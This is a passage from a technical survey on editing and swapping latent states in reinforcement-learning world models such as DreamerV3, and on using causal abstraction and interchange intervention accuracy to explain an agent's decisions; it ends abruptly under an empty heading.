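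In a transformer world model such as IRIS, the researcher replaces the tokens covering the box with tokens for empty floor, preferably taken from a twin run. As with Dreamer 4, the researcher also has to replace the box's tokens in earlier frames. Zhang replaced single tokens in Breakout with zeros, an average token or a random token from the model's list of 512. All three methods ranked the tokens' importance similarly. The most important token covered the score and some of the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. But a row of zeros doesn't represent empty floor, so this test identifies which tokens the model's predictions depend on, not what the model would predict if the object were absent.

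### Why h and z have to agree

h_t and z_t can both encode the box, so editing only one of them can give the actor a state that contradicts itself.

Suppose the researcher removes the box from h_t but keeps the old z_t. If z_t also encodes the box, the actor may still turn left because of it, and the memory update will write the box back into h_{t+1}. If the researcher instead edits only z_t, the actor can still read the box from h_t and may turn left. At the next step, the model computes z_{t+1} from a memory that still contains the box, so the new code may contain it too.

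At the fork, the researcher edits h_t first and then draws a new code from q(z_t | h'_t, x_t), using the real image and the same random numbers. This works because the box is out of view. If it were still in view, the new code would include the box again, and the researcher would have to edit the code or the image too. Copying both h_t and z_t from a twin run avoids the problem because the model computed them together.

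### What it means to remove an object

The methods so far assume that someone can find the box in a latent state whose dimensions mix several variables. In *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022), changing one dimension of the proposed model's latent state changed only one variable of the simulated world, while the dimensions of a recurrent state-space model (RSSM) mixed several. World models that represent each object separately could make edits easier, but what it means to remove an object depends on how the designers divided up the state.

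Object-centred models divide the latent state into slots, ideally one per object. To remove a box, for example, the researcher deletes its slot and leaves the others unchanged. This assumes that the box fills exactly one slot and that the other slots contain no information about it.

*Causal-JEPA* shows how a missing slot can be ambiguous. During training, it hides some objects' slots and makes the model infer their contents from the other objects. The model therefore learns to treat a hidden slot as unknown, and it may infer a box from the rest of the scene. To represent an empty branch, the researcher needs the representation the model produces when shown one. The model can also be used for planning, so a successful edit to a slot could change an agent's action.

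*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the state differently. It starts from a world model of the Dreamer 4 type and re-encodes each frame into four groups, according to whether the agent can control something and whether it matters for reward. An immovable box that blocks the agent's way to a reward belongs in the uncontrollable, reward-relevant group, along with every other fixed obstacle. Clearing that group would remove them all, so the researcher still needs one of the earlier methods to single out the box.

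Removing a background should be easier. Jha and colleagues rendered the same simulator states with two different backgrounds and measured which parts of the representation changed. In two tasks, 79 and 74 per cent of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44 and 46 per cent in the corresponding parts of the original representation. They did not test whether everything relevant to reward stays in the reward-relevant groups. Their planner's reward predictor takes all four groups as input, so information about the box might still reach the planner after someone clears the box from one group.

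### Controls

An edit that makes the agent turn right is evidence for the box explanation only if other edits don't do the same. The simplest control runs the editing code without changing anything. With the same random numbers, every action probability should stay exactly the same. A related check copies between two runs in which the same action is best. In the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, the action stayed the same in all 144 such cases, so copying alone did not break the model.

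A second control edits the latent state by the same amount in a random direction. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports a test of this kind on V-JEPA 2, a video model with 326 million parameters. The experimenters made 400 artificial clips showing motion in eight directions and found a subspace that encoded the direction of motion. A probe identified this direction with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7. Erasing the subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of erasing random directions. In real video the ratio was 5.3.

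The comparison matters because the motion subspace was spread over 57 per cent of the model's dimensions, so switching off a few of them couldn't have removed motion. The study edited a frozen encoder with no agent attached, so it shows that the encoder uses the motion subspace, but not that any decision depends on it.

Random directions can be too weak a control, because a latent state may have thousands of dimensions and a random direction will barely change the few that affect the actor. For the corridor, a stronger control would take the difference between two ordinary states without a box, scale it to the same length as the edit, and add that instead.

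The researcher should also edit a feature that is not expected to affect the choice, such as the colour of the represented box. If changing the colour also sends the agent right, the edits have probably just disrupted its usual left turn.

Finally, the edit should not change unrelated variables, so probes for the agent's speed and position and for the location of the walls should give the same readings before and after.

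All of these checks need runs that the researcher did not use to design the edit. Yao and colleagues tested ten ways of computing edits on three world models and three tasks. In 25 of the 90 combinations, edits that improved the model's predictions on validation runs made them worse on new runs.

### Edits to Dreamer itself

Few published experiments edit the latent state of a Dreamer model. Yao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although they studied predictions, not choices. They let DreamerV3 predict four frames without new images, edited the logits of its prior once while leaving h unchanged, and compared the next predicted frame with the real one. As a reference, they inserted the logits the model computes from the real image. The table gives the immediate improvement, in percentage points, in scores for how well the predicted frame matches the game's map, the pole's position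 or the terrain.

| Edit | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from the real image | +2.71 | +0.52 | +1.06 |
| Probe, solved for the target value | +0.28 | −0.16 | +0.03 |
| Difference of means | +0.06 | −0.35 | +0.002 |
| Learned subspace | −0.21 | +2.57 | +0.07 |

The probe and difference-of-means edits did almost nothing, and in Crafter none of the ten methods had an effect clearly different from zero. Each task had only 15 to 36 training events, so larger datasets might give better results. To test whether the problem was an edit's direction or its size, the researchers rescaled the reference edit to the same size. For one method in Crafter, the reference direction still helped at that size while the method's own direction did harm, so the size of that method's edit wasn't the problem.

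In Cartpole, the learned edit did better than the logits from the real image, possibly because h had drifted during the four unseen frames. The decoder reads both h and z, so a learned code could compensate for errors in h that an accurate code would leave in place.

Researchers can check an edit in predicted images only if they can detect the edited object there. Yao and colleagues first planned to include Breakout, but a detector found the ball in none of DreamerV3's 1,992 predicted frames, so they could not have measured whether an edit moved it correctly.

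The experiment could not have shown why Dreamer makes a choice, because the researchers fixed the actions in advance and edited the prior, which a Dreamer agent does not use when it acts. To study a choice, they would have needed to edit h and the posterior's code and then let the actor respond. WorldModelLens includes an adapter for DreamerV3 that gives access to these parts, but Challagundla and colleagues describe the tool as alpha software. They demonstrate it on I-JEPA, an image model with no actor, and say their full-scale study of Dreamer is still in progress.

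## Does an edit survive the model's own dynamics?

A latent edit changes the state at one step, and the agent then keeps updating it. DreamerV3's actor uses the edited state immediately, so an edit meant to explain a single turn only has to last one action. It has to last longer if the behaviour takes several steps or if the agent is a planner, because an edit that fades after two imagined steps will have little effect on a collision predicted ten steps ahead.

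### Two ways to lose an edit

If the researcher erases the box while the camera still shows it, the next memory may contain no box, but the posterior also depends on the new image, which still shows the box. The new code therefore includes the box again, and the update copies it into the memory one step later. At the fork the box is out of view, so the next image does not restore it. But if the edit makes the agent turn right, the box soon comes into view and the agent may turn round. Its first action reflects only the edit, while later actions also reflect the new evidence. Similarly, a view of the empty branch can remove a box that the researcher wrote in.

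The recurrent update can undo an edit even when the model receives no new image. It computes each number in the new memory from all the old ones, so the edited part mixes with the rest. If the model keeps 80 per cent of a change at each step, about 7 per cent (0.8¹²) is left after 12 steps.

An edit may survive mixing by moving to other parts of the state, where it still affects predictions. A probe trained on the original location would then fail to detect it, so researchers also need to measure later predictions or actions.

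### One patch, repeated edits and masked observations

The simplest experiment is to patch the latent state once and let the agent continue with its ordinary observations. This shows what the agent does at the moment of the patch and how soon it returns to its earlier behavior, but not whether the new observations or the recurrent update caused the return.

Repeating the edit at every step counteracts both. Hong and colleagues steered their robots this way, and the method suits behaviour that lasts, such as keeping to one side of a corridor. But because the researcher supplies the information again at each step, the experiment cannot show that the world model would have retained it. Adding the same vector each time can also make the edit grow. If the model keeps 80 per cent of a change at each step, repeated additions build up towards five times the original size, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Setting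 the variable to a fixed value avoids this growth. Both methods keep overriding the camera input, so an agent that loses its record of the box at every step may drive into it.

In the third design, the researcher applies one patch and then withholds the images, so the RSSM runs on its prior. After that, only the model's own dynamics can preserve or undo the edit. Dreamer's actor can still choose actions, and it was trained on such states in imagined rollouts. Withholding images changes behaviour by itself, so the right comparison is an unedited run with images withheld from the same step. A planner's imagined rollouts normally run this way, since they never include new observations.

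### Eight unaided steps in DreamerV3

Yao and colleagues used the third design to measure how long a single edit lasted. They inserted the values that a model computes from the real image, then let it predict eight more frames without help. They tested DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, which predicts latent states with a transformer. The edit improved the average accuracy of the later frames in all nine combinations of model and task, but in five the gain shrank as the prediction went on. In one CoinRun example, the edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, the edited run scored 70.0 per cent and the unedited run 61.3, so about a third of the gain remained.

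DreamerV3's smaller gains persisted fairly well. In Cartpole and CoinRun, the average gain over the eight later frames was slightly higher than the immediate gain. But in Crafter it was 1.24 points, less than half the immediate gain of 2.71.

Yao and colleagues returned one part of the state at a time to its unedited value to find out which part carried the effect. In DreamerV3, the gain remained when they restored the code z but disappeared when they restored the memory h. They had edited only the scores that determine z, so the effect must have passed into h through the memory update. To check whether a patch is still active in Dreamer, a researcher should therefore look in h, even if the patch changed only z. In DIAMOND, the newest generated frame carried the effect.

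### Two colliding discs

Liu and Chen run a harder test of whether one small patch can put a world model on a specified different future and whether the model then stays on it. In their simulated world, two discs move in a square arena and bounce off the walls and each other. The world model has about 496,000 parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers. Like an RSSM, it combines recurrent memory with a component that comes from a posterior when a disc is visible and from a prior when it is not, but it draws no random samples.

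The setting is much simpler than Dreamer's. The model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers, so it never has to find a disc in an image. There is no actor and every action is zero, so no agent makes a choice. The experiments test whether a latent edit can last, as it must to explain extended behaviour, but they do not explain any behaviour. The study and its sequel are preprints by the same two researchers at Fudan University.

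In the main experiment, the model observes the discs at steps 0 to 4 and again at step 7. The researchers then request a change, for instance that one disc should be moving faster to the right, and apply this patch:

```
z* = z + U c
c  = W [requested velocity change, current positions and velocities] + b
```

Here z is the whole 192-number state, not just the code. To find the directions in U, Liu and Chen ran 1,024 pairs of cases that differed only in one velocity component at step 7. They subtracted the latent states within each pair and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the squared differences. They fitted W and b by linear regression on the same pairs. In the test, the formula receives the disc's real situation and the request, but not the native counterfactual. After the patch, the model runs for 12 steps with no observations or further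 edits.

The patch's rank is the number of directions in U. Liu and Chen tried ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32, and 4 was the smallest that passed. A request could change four velocity components (two for each disc), which may be why one or two directions were too few. They did not try three, and they do not claim that the model's state is four-dimensional or that each direction stands for a physical quantity.

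### Error limits and replication

A patched run passed if it met five error limits that Liu and Chen had fixed beforehand. Four of them, in multiples of each quantity's typical spread, were:

| Error | Discs never touch | Discs touch |
|---|---|---|
| Edited velocity, at the patch | 0.389 | 0.467 |
| Derived quantities such as the distance between discs, at the patch | 0.653 | 0.657 |
| All positions and velocities, over the next 12 steps | 0.287 | 0.551 |
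| Worst error in a quantity that should not change, at the patch | 0.339 | 0.256 |

The fifth limit covered violations of the simulated physics, such as discs that overlap. In the second group of cases, the discs touch in the original run, and the edit changes what follows. A model passed only if, in each group, at least 80 per cent of its 256 runs met all five limits and the median errors did too.

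After choosing rank 4 on three development models, Liu and Chen froze the procedure and trained three new models. They had decided in advance that two of the three must pass.

| New model | Discs never touch | Discs touch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

The controls included a run without a patch, a random patch of the same length, a patch for the other disc and a patch at the wrong time. All gave the results the plan required, and the random patch failed in all three models. A formula fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three models.

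The limits are generous, however, compared with the edits, which changed a velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. Velocities typically spread by about 0.4, so a limit of 0.389 allows an error of about 0.16. An unpatched model that was otherwise accurate would be wrong by only 0.066 or 0.132 on the two smaller edits. If the discs never touched, its average error over the next 12 steps would be at most about 0.2, also within the limit. If the three sizes were equally common, an unpatched model could pass up to two thirds of these runs. That would not meet the 80 per cent requirement, but the third model's 71.1 per cent is not far above two thirds. The largest edits are the real test, and separate results for each size would make the evidence easier to judge.

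Yao and colleagues tried the same kind of patch on their three larger models, with small and inconsistent results. In DreamerV3, its average effect over the eight later frames was −0.10 points in Crafter, +1.09 in Cartpole and +0.38 in CoinRun. In the other two models, it never reached 0.3 points. They were correcting inaccurate predictions rather than trying to produce a different future, so this was not a direct replication.

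### The effect of training on counterfactuals

In half of the runs used to train Liu and Chen's models, a disc's velocity changed abruptly at one step, just as in the test. To see how much this mattered, Liu and Chen trained three models on each of three mixtures, all with the same number of runs. They then changed both velocity components of one disc and showed the result to the model as an ordinary observation.

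| Training runs | Median error at the last step | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0.179 | 88.1% |
| Half with one component changed | 0.130 | 95.7% |
| A quarter with one changed, a quarter with both | 0.050 | 96.1% |

Counterfactual training therefore made the predictions more accurate, but the models mostly worked without it. These figures are for changes that the models observed. When Liu and Chen made the same double changes with a rank-4 patch, 90.1 per cent of runs passed in the second group of models and 98.0 per cent in the third, even though they had fitted the patch only to single changes. They did not patch the models trained only on ordinary runs. Those models are the most like Dreamer, which learns from its own experience, so it remains open whether such a small patch would last in an agent with ordinary training.

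### The position edit that failed

Liu and Chen also tried to move a disc. They shifted one of its coordinates by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, left the velocities alone and built a patch in the same way as before. At every distance, the patched predictions passed the basic test in all three development models, but so did predictions with no patch and those with a random patch of equal length. No model met the further requirement that a patch for the wrong disc should do worse, so Liu and Chen count the position edit as a failure.

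The size of the shifts probably explains much of this. Even a shift of 0.20 is only about a third of the typical spread in positions, which is about 0.6, so a model that did not respond to the requested shift would still come close to the right answer. A larger shift or a different patch might work, and the failure does not mean that the latent state lacks information about position. Without the controls, the same data would have looked like a success in all three models.

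### Following the correction through the Jacobians

A patch that lasts 12 steps might stay in the four directions where it entered, or it might spread to others. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tracked the correction δ_k, the patched state minus the unpatched state k steps after the patch.

To predict where it would go, they used Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table that gives, for each number in the current state, how much a tiny change in it would alter each number in the next state. For this model the table has 192 rows and 192 columns. Multiplying the tables for successive steps gives the effect of a tiny change several steps later. With T for the model's one-step update:

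```
J_k = ∂T/∂z, at the unpatched state k steps after the patch
Φ_k = J_{k−1} J_{k−2} … J_0
δ_k ≈ Φ_k δ_0
```

Multiplying the original directions by the same chain, Φ_k U, gives their image at step k.

A single disc with one position and one velocity illustrates the calculation. Each step lasts 0.25 units of time, so the new position is the old one plus 0.25 times the velocity:

```
J   = [ 1  0.25 ]        J¹² = [ 1  3 ]
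      [ 0  1    ]              [ 0  1 ]
```

If a patch raises the velocity by 0.2, then after 12 steps the position differs by 0.6 and the velocity still differs by 0.2. Only 10 per cent of the squared difference, 0.04 out of 0.40, now lies in the velocity direction. The edit is still fully present, because the faster disc is exactly where it should be. The dynamics map the velocity direction to a new direction, closer to position, and the whole difference lies along it.

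Chen and Liu found a similar pattern in three trained models. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the squared correction lay in the original four directions, while 86.9 to 97.4 per cent lay in their image. After 12 steps, the ranges were 1.4 to 10.6 per cent and 87.8 to 98.3 per cent. A random correction would have about 2 per cent of its squared length in any four of 192 dimensions, so little of the correction stayed in its original directions. In the one-disc example, 94 per cent is still in the velocity direction after the first step. The correction turns much faster in the trained models, and this must be due to how the network encodes motion, not just to the motion itself.

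The high figures at later steps still need to be compared with those for four random starting directions carried forward in the same way. Repeated multiplication by Jacobians tends to turn many different directions towards the few that grow fastest, so the random directions might also capture a good part of the correction by step 12. This matters much less after a single step.

### Restarting from the predicted correction

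A direction can account for most of a correction's length and still miss the part that affects the future. Chen and Liu therefore took the unpatched state at step k, added the correction that the Jacobian chain predicted, and let the full model run from there. They compared its predictions with those from the native counterfactual:

```
recovery = (error unpatched − error restarted) / (error unpatched − error patched)
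```

If the error is 0.50 without a patch, 0.10 with the patch and 0.14 after the restart, recovery is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. The predicted correction lies within the image of the original four directions, so high recovery means a four-dimensional correction is enough to redirect the model, provided its directions change from step to step.

Ten models were trained for this test, and one failed a check on its ordinary predictions. In the other nine, median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034 and was above 0.85 in 17 of 18 combinations of model and group. Seven of the ten models passed a stricter version of the test, which also required the restart to beat a reversed correction, a correction for the wrong disc and a different correction from the same four-dimensional subspace. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for that success rate runs from 40 to 89 per cent.

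Chen and Liu repeated the test on three models with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that does not keep separate memories for the two discs. Its state has 384 numbers, and the smallest rank that worked in development was 6. Capture by the moving image ranged from 93.6 to 99.7 per cent and recovery from 0.894 to 0.986. These results support the idea that the pattern does not depend on one architecture. But they calculated the LSTM's patch from the native counterfactual, so they did not show that a formula could produce it from a request alone.

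### Where the linear account breaks down

Jacobians describe the effects of very small changes, so they can mispredict the effect of a full patch. When Chen and Liu used only the Jacobians from the unpatched run to predict the patch's effect on the next eight states, the errors in three models were 0.42, 0.25 and 0.19 of the true effect when the discs never touched, and 1.16, 0.85 and 0.62 when they did. An error above 1 is worse than predicting no effect. The restart test avoids most of this problem because it uses the linear prediction only up to step k and runs the full model from there.

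The account works better for smaller changes. Chen and Liu made perturbations a tenth as long as the patch in 52 directions. Jacobians taken at the patched state predicted the ranking of the perturbations' effects almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.999. The ranking was fairly easy to predict, since Chen and Liu had chosen some of the directions for their very large or zero predicted effects.

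Collisions make the linear prediction worse because a slight change in velocity can decide whether two discs meet, and Jacobians from a run with a collision describe what follows that collision. A slight change can likewise decide which way an agent turns at a fork. Once a patch makes the agent turn right, its actions and observations differ from those of the run in which it turned left, and the Jacobians from the left-turning run soon stop describing its state. This problem doesn't arise in the disc experiments because every action is set to zero.

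## When do swaps of latent states justify an explanation of a decision?

An edit can change an agent's behaviour for many steps without explaining any of its decisions. To explain a decision, the researcher also needs an account of how the agent decides, precise enough to predict what each edit will do. For the box at the fork, the account was simply that without the box, the agent should behave as it does in an empty corridor. Many decisions depend on several variables, so their accounts must specify how the variables combine. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks since 2021, provides a test for such accounts.

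### The criterion

The researcher writes down a high-level causal model, a small set of named variables and rules proposed as an account of how the agent decides, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The model explains the network if changing a variable in the model and making the matching change in the network always give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as:

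```
τ( L_i(x) ) = H_τ(i)( τ(x) )
```

L_i(x) is the network's state on input x after intervention i. H is the high-level model, and τ translates the network's values and interventions into those of H. The equation has to hold for every input and every intervention.

Nobody can test every intervention, so researchers use interchange interventions. They choose two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the base, but set the part matched to one variable in the high-level model to the value it had on the source. They then make the same swap in the high-level model to find out what the output should be. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

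Good performance on ordinary inputs does not guarantee a high IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the high-level model's on six of them, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent.

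*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from the view that explaining something means identifying what made a difference to it, and so answering questions about what would have happened otherwise. On this view, agreement under swaps counts as an explanation because the high-level model can then be used to answer such questions about the network, with far fewer variables. The definitions of abstraction are still disputed, however. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that an abstraction, as currently defined, can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that does not.

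### An agent that goes to the nearer object

Suppose an agent stands between a ball and a cube, which lie in opposite directions, and walks to one of them. The proposed high-level model has two distance variables and one rule:

```
B = distance to the ball
C = distance to the cube
action = go to the ball if B < C, otherwise go to the cube
```

In a rival model, the agent goes to whichever object is on its right. Both models correctly predict what the agent does in the four runs below, so we cannot tell them apart from its ordinary behaviour.

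| Run | B | C | Object on the right | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Ball | Ball |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Cube | Cube |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Ball | Ball |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | Cube | Cube |

The researcher now swaps one distance at a time. To swap B with run 1 as the base and run 2 as the source, the researcher copies the part of run 2's latent state that represents the ball's distance into run 1. The rest of run 1's state, including any record of which object is on the right, stays the same. The ball's represented distance becomes 6 and the cube's is still 5, so the nearer-object model predicts that the agent will go to the cube. The rival model predicts that it will go to the ball, which is still on the right. The last column gives the choices of an imagined agent.

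| Base | Source | Swapped | New B, C | Nearer-object model | Right-hand model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | B | 6, 5 | Cube | Ball | Cube |
| 2 | 1 | B | 2, 3 | Ball | Cube | Ball |
| 1 | 3 | B | 4, 5 | Ball | Ball | Ball |
| 3 | 4 | B | 9, 7 | Cube | Ball | Cube |
| 1 | 2 | C | 2, 3 | Ball | Ball | Ball |
| 2 | 3 | C | 6, 7 | Ball | Cube | Cube |
| 4 | 1 | C | 9, 5 | Cube | Cube | Cube |
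| 3 | 2 | C | 4, 3 | Cube | Ball | Cube |

The nearer-object model correctly predicts the agent's action in seven of the eight swaps, an IIA of 87.5 per cent, and the right-hand model does so in four, or 50 per cent. Their predictions differ for five swaps, and the agent does what the nearer-object model predicts in four of those. If the researcher had chosen only the three swaps where the models agree, both would have scored 100 per cent. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. Pairs are most informative when rival models predict different actions for them.

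In the one failure, the agent went to a cube at distance 7 instead of a ball at distance 6. The agent may represent distances imprecisely or favour the object on the right when the distances are close, but eight swaps are too few to tell.

The right-hand model also needs its own test. It contains no distances, so for every swap in the table it predicts that the agent will choose as it did in the base run. The model would therefore get a perfect score even if the edits had no effect, perhaps because the researcher picked the wrong part of the latent state. A fairer test copies the record of which object is on the right and leaves the distances unchanged. With run 1 as the base and run 2 as the source, the right-hand model then predicts the cube, and the nearer-object model predicts the ball.

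The relevant swaps for explaining why the agent went to the ball in run 1 are those with run 1 as the base. Raising the ball's distance from 2 to 4 left the choice unchanged, and raising it to 6 reversed the choice. This is the expected result if the agent chose the ball because it was nearer than the cube, which was at distance 5. If the swaps had failed in run 1, a high score across the other runs would not have justified this explanation.

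### Distributed alignment search

The example assumed that the researcher knew which part of the latent state represented each distance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from the swaps themselves. For an agent that chooses with an actor, the method is:

```
swap         s' = s + R_vᵀ (R_v s° − R_v s)
label        a* = H(x, v ← v(x°))
objective    minimise over R:  −(1/N) Σ log π(a* | s')
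score        IIA = (1/M) Σ 1[ argmax_a π(a | s') = a* ]
```

The first line is the subspace swap described earlier, with a separate matrix R_v for each variable v, such as the ball's distance. R is all of these matrices together. The subspaces for different variables are at right angles, so swapping one variable leaves the others' subspaces unchanged. The base and source situations, x and x°, produce the latent states s and s°. a* is the action the high-level model H predicts for the base situation when v takes its value from the source, and π is the actor's probability for an action. N is the number of swaps used for training, and M is the number used for scoring. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise.

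Training starts with random subspaces and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the predicted actions more probable, while the agent's weights stay fixed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe producing the labels by freezing the environment, changing the variable in the high-level model and recording that model's next action. They then score R on new swaps.

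In the original distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher chooses the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. Swaps made with either method suit DreamerV3's memory h better than its discrete code z.

A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the method searches for subspaces rather than single units. Their network outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network adds the two units and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit represented the first input, copying its value from (1, 1) into (0, 1) would change the answer to "true", but the sum is only 1.54. The inputs are instead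 represented along directions that don't line up with the units, and rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that each equal one input. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true".

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model checks each pair separately, then compares the results. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found an eight-dimensional subspace of the first layer for each check, with an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of individual units reached only 0.60, and guessing gives about 0.50. A rival high-level model that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA never rose above 0.55. These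 scores were computed on the swaps used for training, so they measure how well the best subspaces fit those swaps and not how well they would work on new swaps.

Even a perfect score may not show how a network represents a variable. In another experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word implied the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could split it into two smaller subspaces, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Likewise, a subspace that seems to encode "the ball is nearer" may instead encode the two distances.

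### When the agent acts over several steps

The networks in these experiments answer once and stop. An agent acts repeatedly, and its latent state at one step affects the next. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that one can unroll a system with such loops through time, treating each variable at each step as a separate one. The ball's distance B becomes B_0, B_1, B_2 and so on, and the high-level model needs a rule for getting from one to the next. Here are two possible rules:

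```
look again    B_{t+1} = distance to the ball in the new image
remember      B_{t+1} = B_t − 1 after a step towards the ball,
                        B_t + 1 after a step away from it
```

In run 1, the ball is 2 steps away and the cube 5. If we set the represented distance of the ball to 6, the agent should take its first step towards the cube under either rule. The ball is then really 3 steps away and the cube 4. An agent that looks again should turn back to the ball, while one that remembers has a distance of 7 for the ball and should carry on to the cube. We can therefore distinguish these accounts by the agent's second action, but not by its first.

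Scoring only the first action after a swap tests the high-level model's account of how the agent decides without also testing its account of how the environment changes. The agent's action determines what it sees next, so to predict later actions the model must also describe how each step changes the distances. If that description is wrong, the IIA will fall even when the account of the agent is right.

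To test memory over several steps, a researcher may want to carry a swapped value forward. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions for this purpose, in which the source of a swap can be a run that already includes a swap. For example, the researcher could change the ball's distance at step 0, record what the agent's latent state contains at step 1, and copy that value into step 1 of an unedited run. If the agent remembers distances, it should then go to the cube.

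The number of possible swaps grows quickly with the number of variables. Two distances at each of ten steps make 20 variables, and there are over a million ways to choose which of them to swap, even for a single pair of runs. A researcher can test only a small sample.

A planner's decision can depend on many imagined rollouts. PlaNet compares many action sequences, so the matching high-level variables are the predicted returns for going to the ball and for going to the cube, rather than two distances in the current state. Each return depends on many predicted states and rewards. The theory allows one high-level variable to correspond to a large group of network variables, but the researcher then has to swap the whole group. DAS is also harder to apply because it relies on gradient descent, and PlaNet's planner repeatedly keeps the best-scoring sequences and drops the rest, an abrupt selection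 that provides little useful gradient.

DreamerV3 samples its actions, which creates a different difficulty. Suppose a swap that should reverse the choice lowers the probability of going to the ball from 0.95 to 0.55. Going to the ball is still the most likely action, so the swap counts as a complete failure under IIA. Reporting the change in probability alongside the score would show that the swap had a large effect in the right direction.

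### How close existing experiments come

Researchers have used causal abstraction mostly on classifiers and language models. No one seems to have published interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a reinforcement-learning agent that acts using a learned world model, although some experiments have tested parts of the criterion.

Liu and Chen's two-disc experiments come closest to an IIA test. The simulator's laws of motion serve as the high-level model, the requested velocity is the variable, and the predicted motion is the output. But the predictions only had to stay within error limits, whereas IIA requires exact agreement, and the experiments involved no decision.

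Liu and Chen also examined whether two variables can change independently, which causal abstraction requires. If the latent state represents a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity separately, changing both should alter the state by the sum of the changes that each produces alone. This held more closely in models trained on a wider range of counterfactuals. Only part of this additive structure lay within the four dimensions of their patch, so those dimensions do not hold everything the model uses to combine the two changes.

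The puzzle-cube experiment described earlier does involve a decision. It measures success by whether the next move suits the substituted position, which works like an IIA with "make a good move for the represented position" as the high-level model. But that account is very general. It implies that the represented position affects the move but doesn't explain how the model gets from the position to the move.

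### Flexible maps can fit the wrong account

DAS looks for variables in linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might encode distance along a curve, in which case the researcher would need a nonlinear alignment map, a function that rearranges the latent state into separate variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network fits any algorithm for the task it performs, so the criterion can't distinguish between those algorithms.

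The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each input leads to a different hidden state, and that every output is reachable from some state at each layer. It also assumes that the network's computations can be put in the same order as the algorithm's and that the network solves the task. Because different inputs lead to different hidden states, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the inputs that produced the two states. Because every output is reachable, the map can then set the swapped state to one that produces whatever the algorithm predicts. For an agent that only met situations like the four runs above, such a map could give both the nearer-object model and the right-hand model perfect scores.

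The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by training. On the task of comparing two pairs, a nonlinear map achieved an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the language model must predict the recipient. The high-level model for this task tracks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Because the explanation fits an untrained network this well, it cannot be used to infer what training produced.

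Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of this freedom. The largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, learned the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as they should if they measure whether the model uses the algorithm. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may compute part of the answer themselves.

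Restricting swaps to linear maps can also miss real variables. At one stage of DIAMOND's decoder, Zhang could recover the ball's position only with a nonlinear probe. If an agent relied on such a representation, a linear swap could fail even though the high-level model was correct. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between the two risks, but they advise linear maps where there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly.

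A linear map does not guarantee a sound result either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and in both tasks found cases where DAS linked a direction that only distinguished inputs to an unrelated direction that controlled the output. The swaps then succeeded through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and they argue that rotations are vulnerable too.

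### New swaps, new situations and untrained networks

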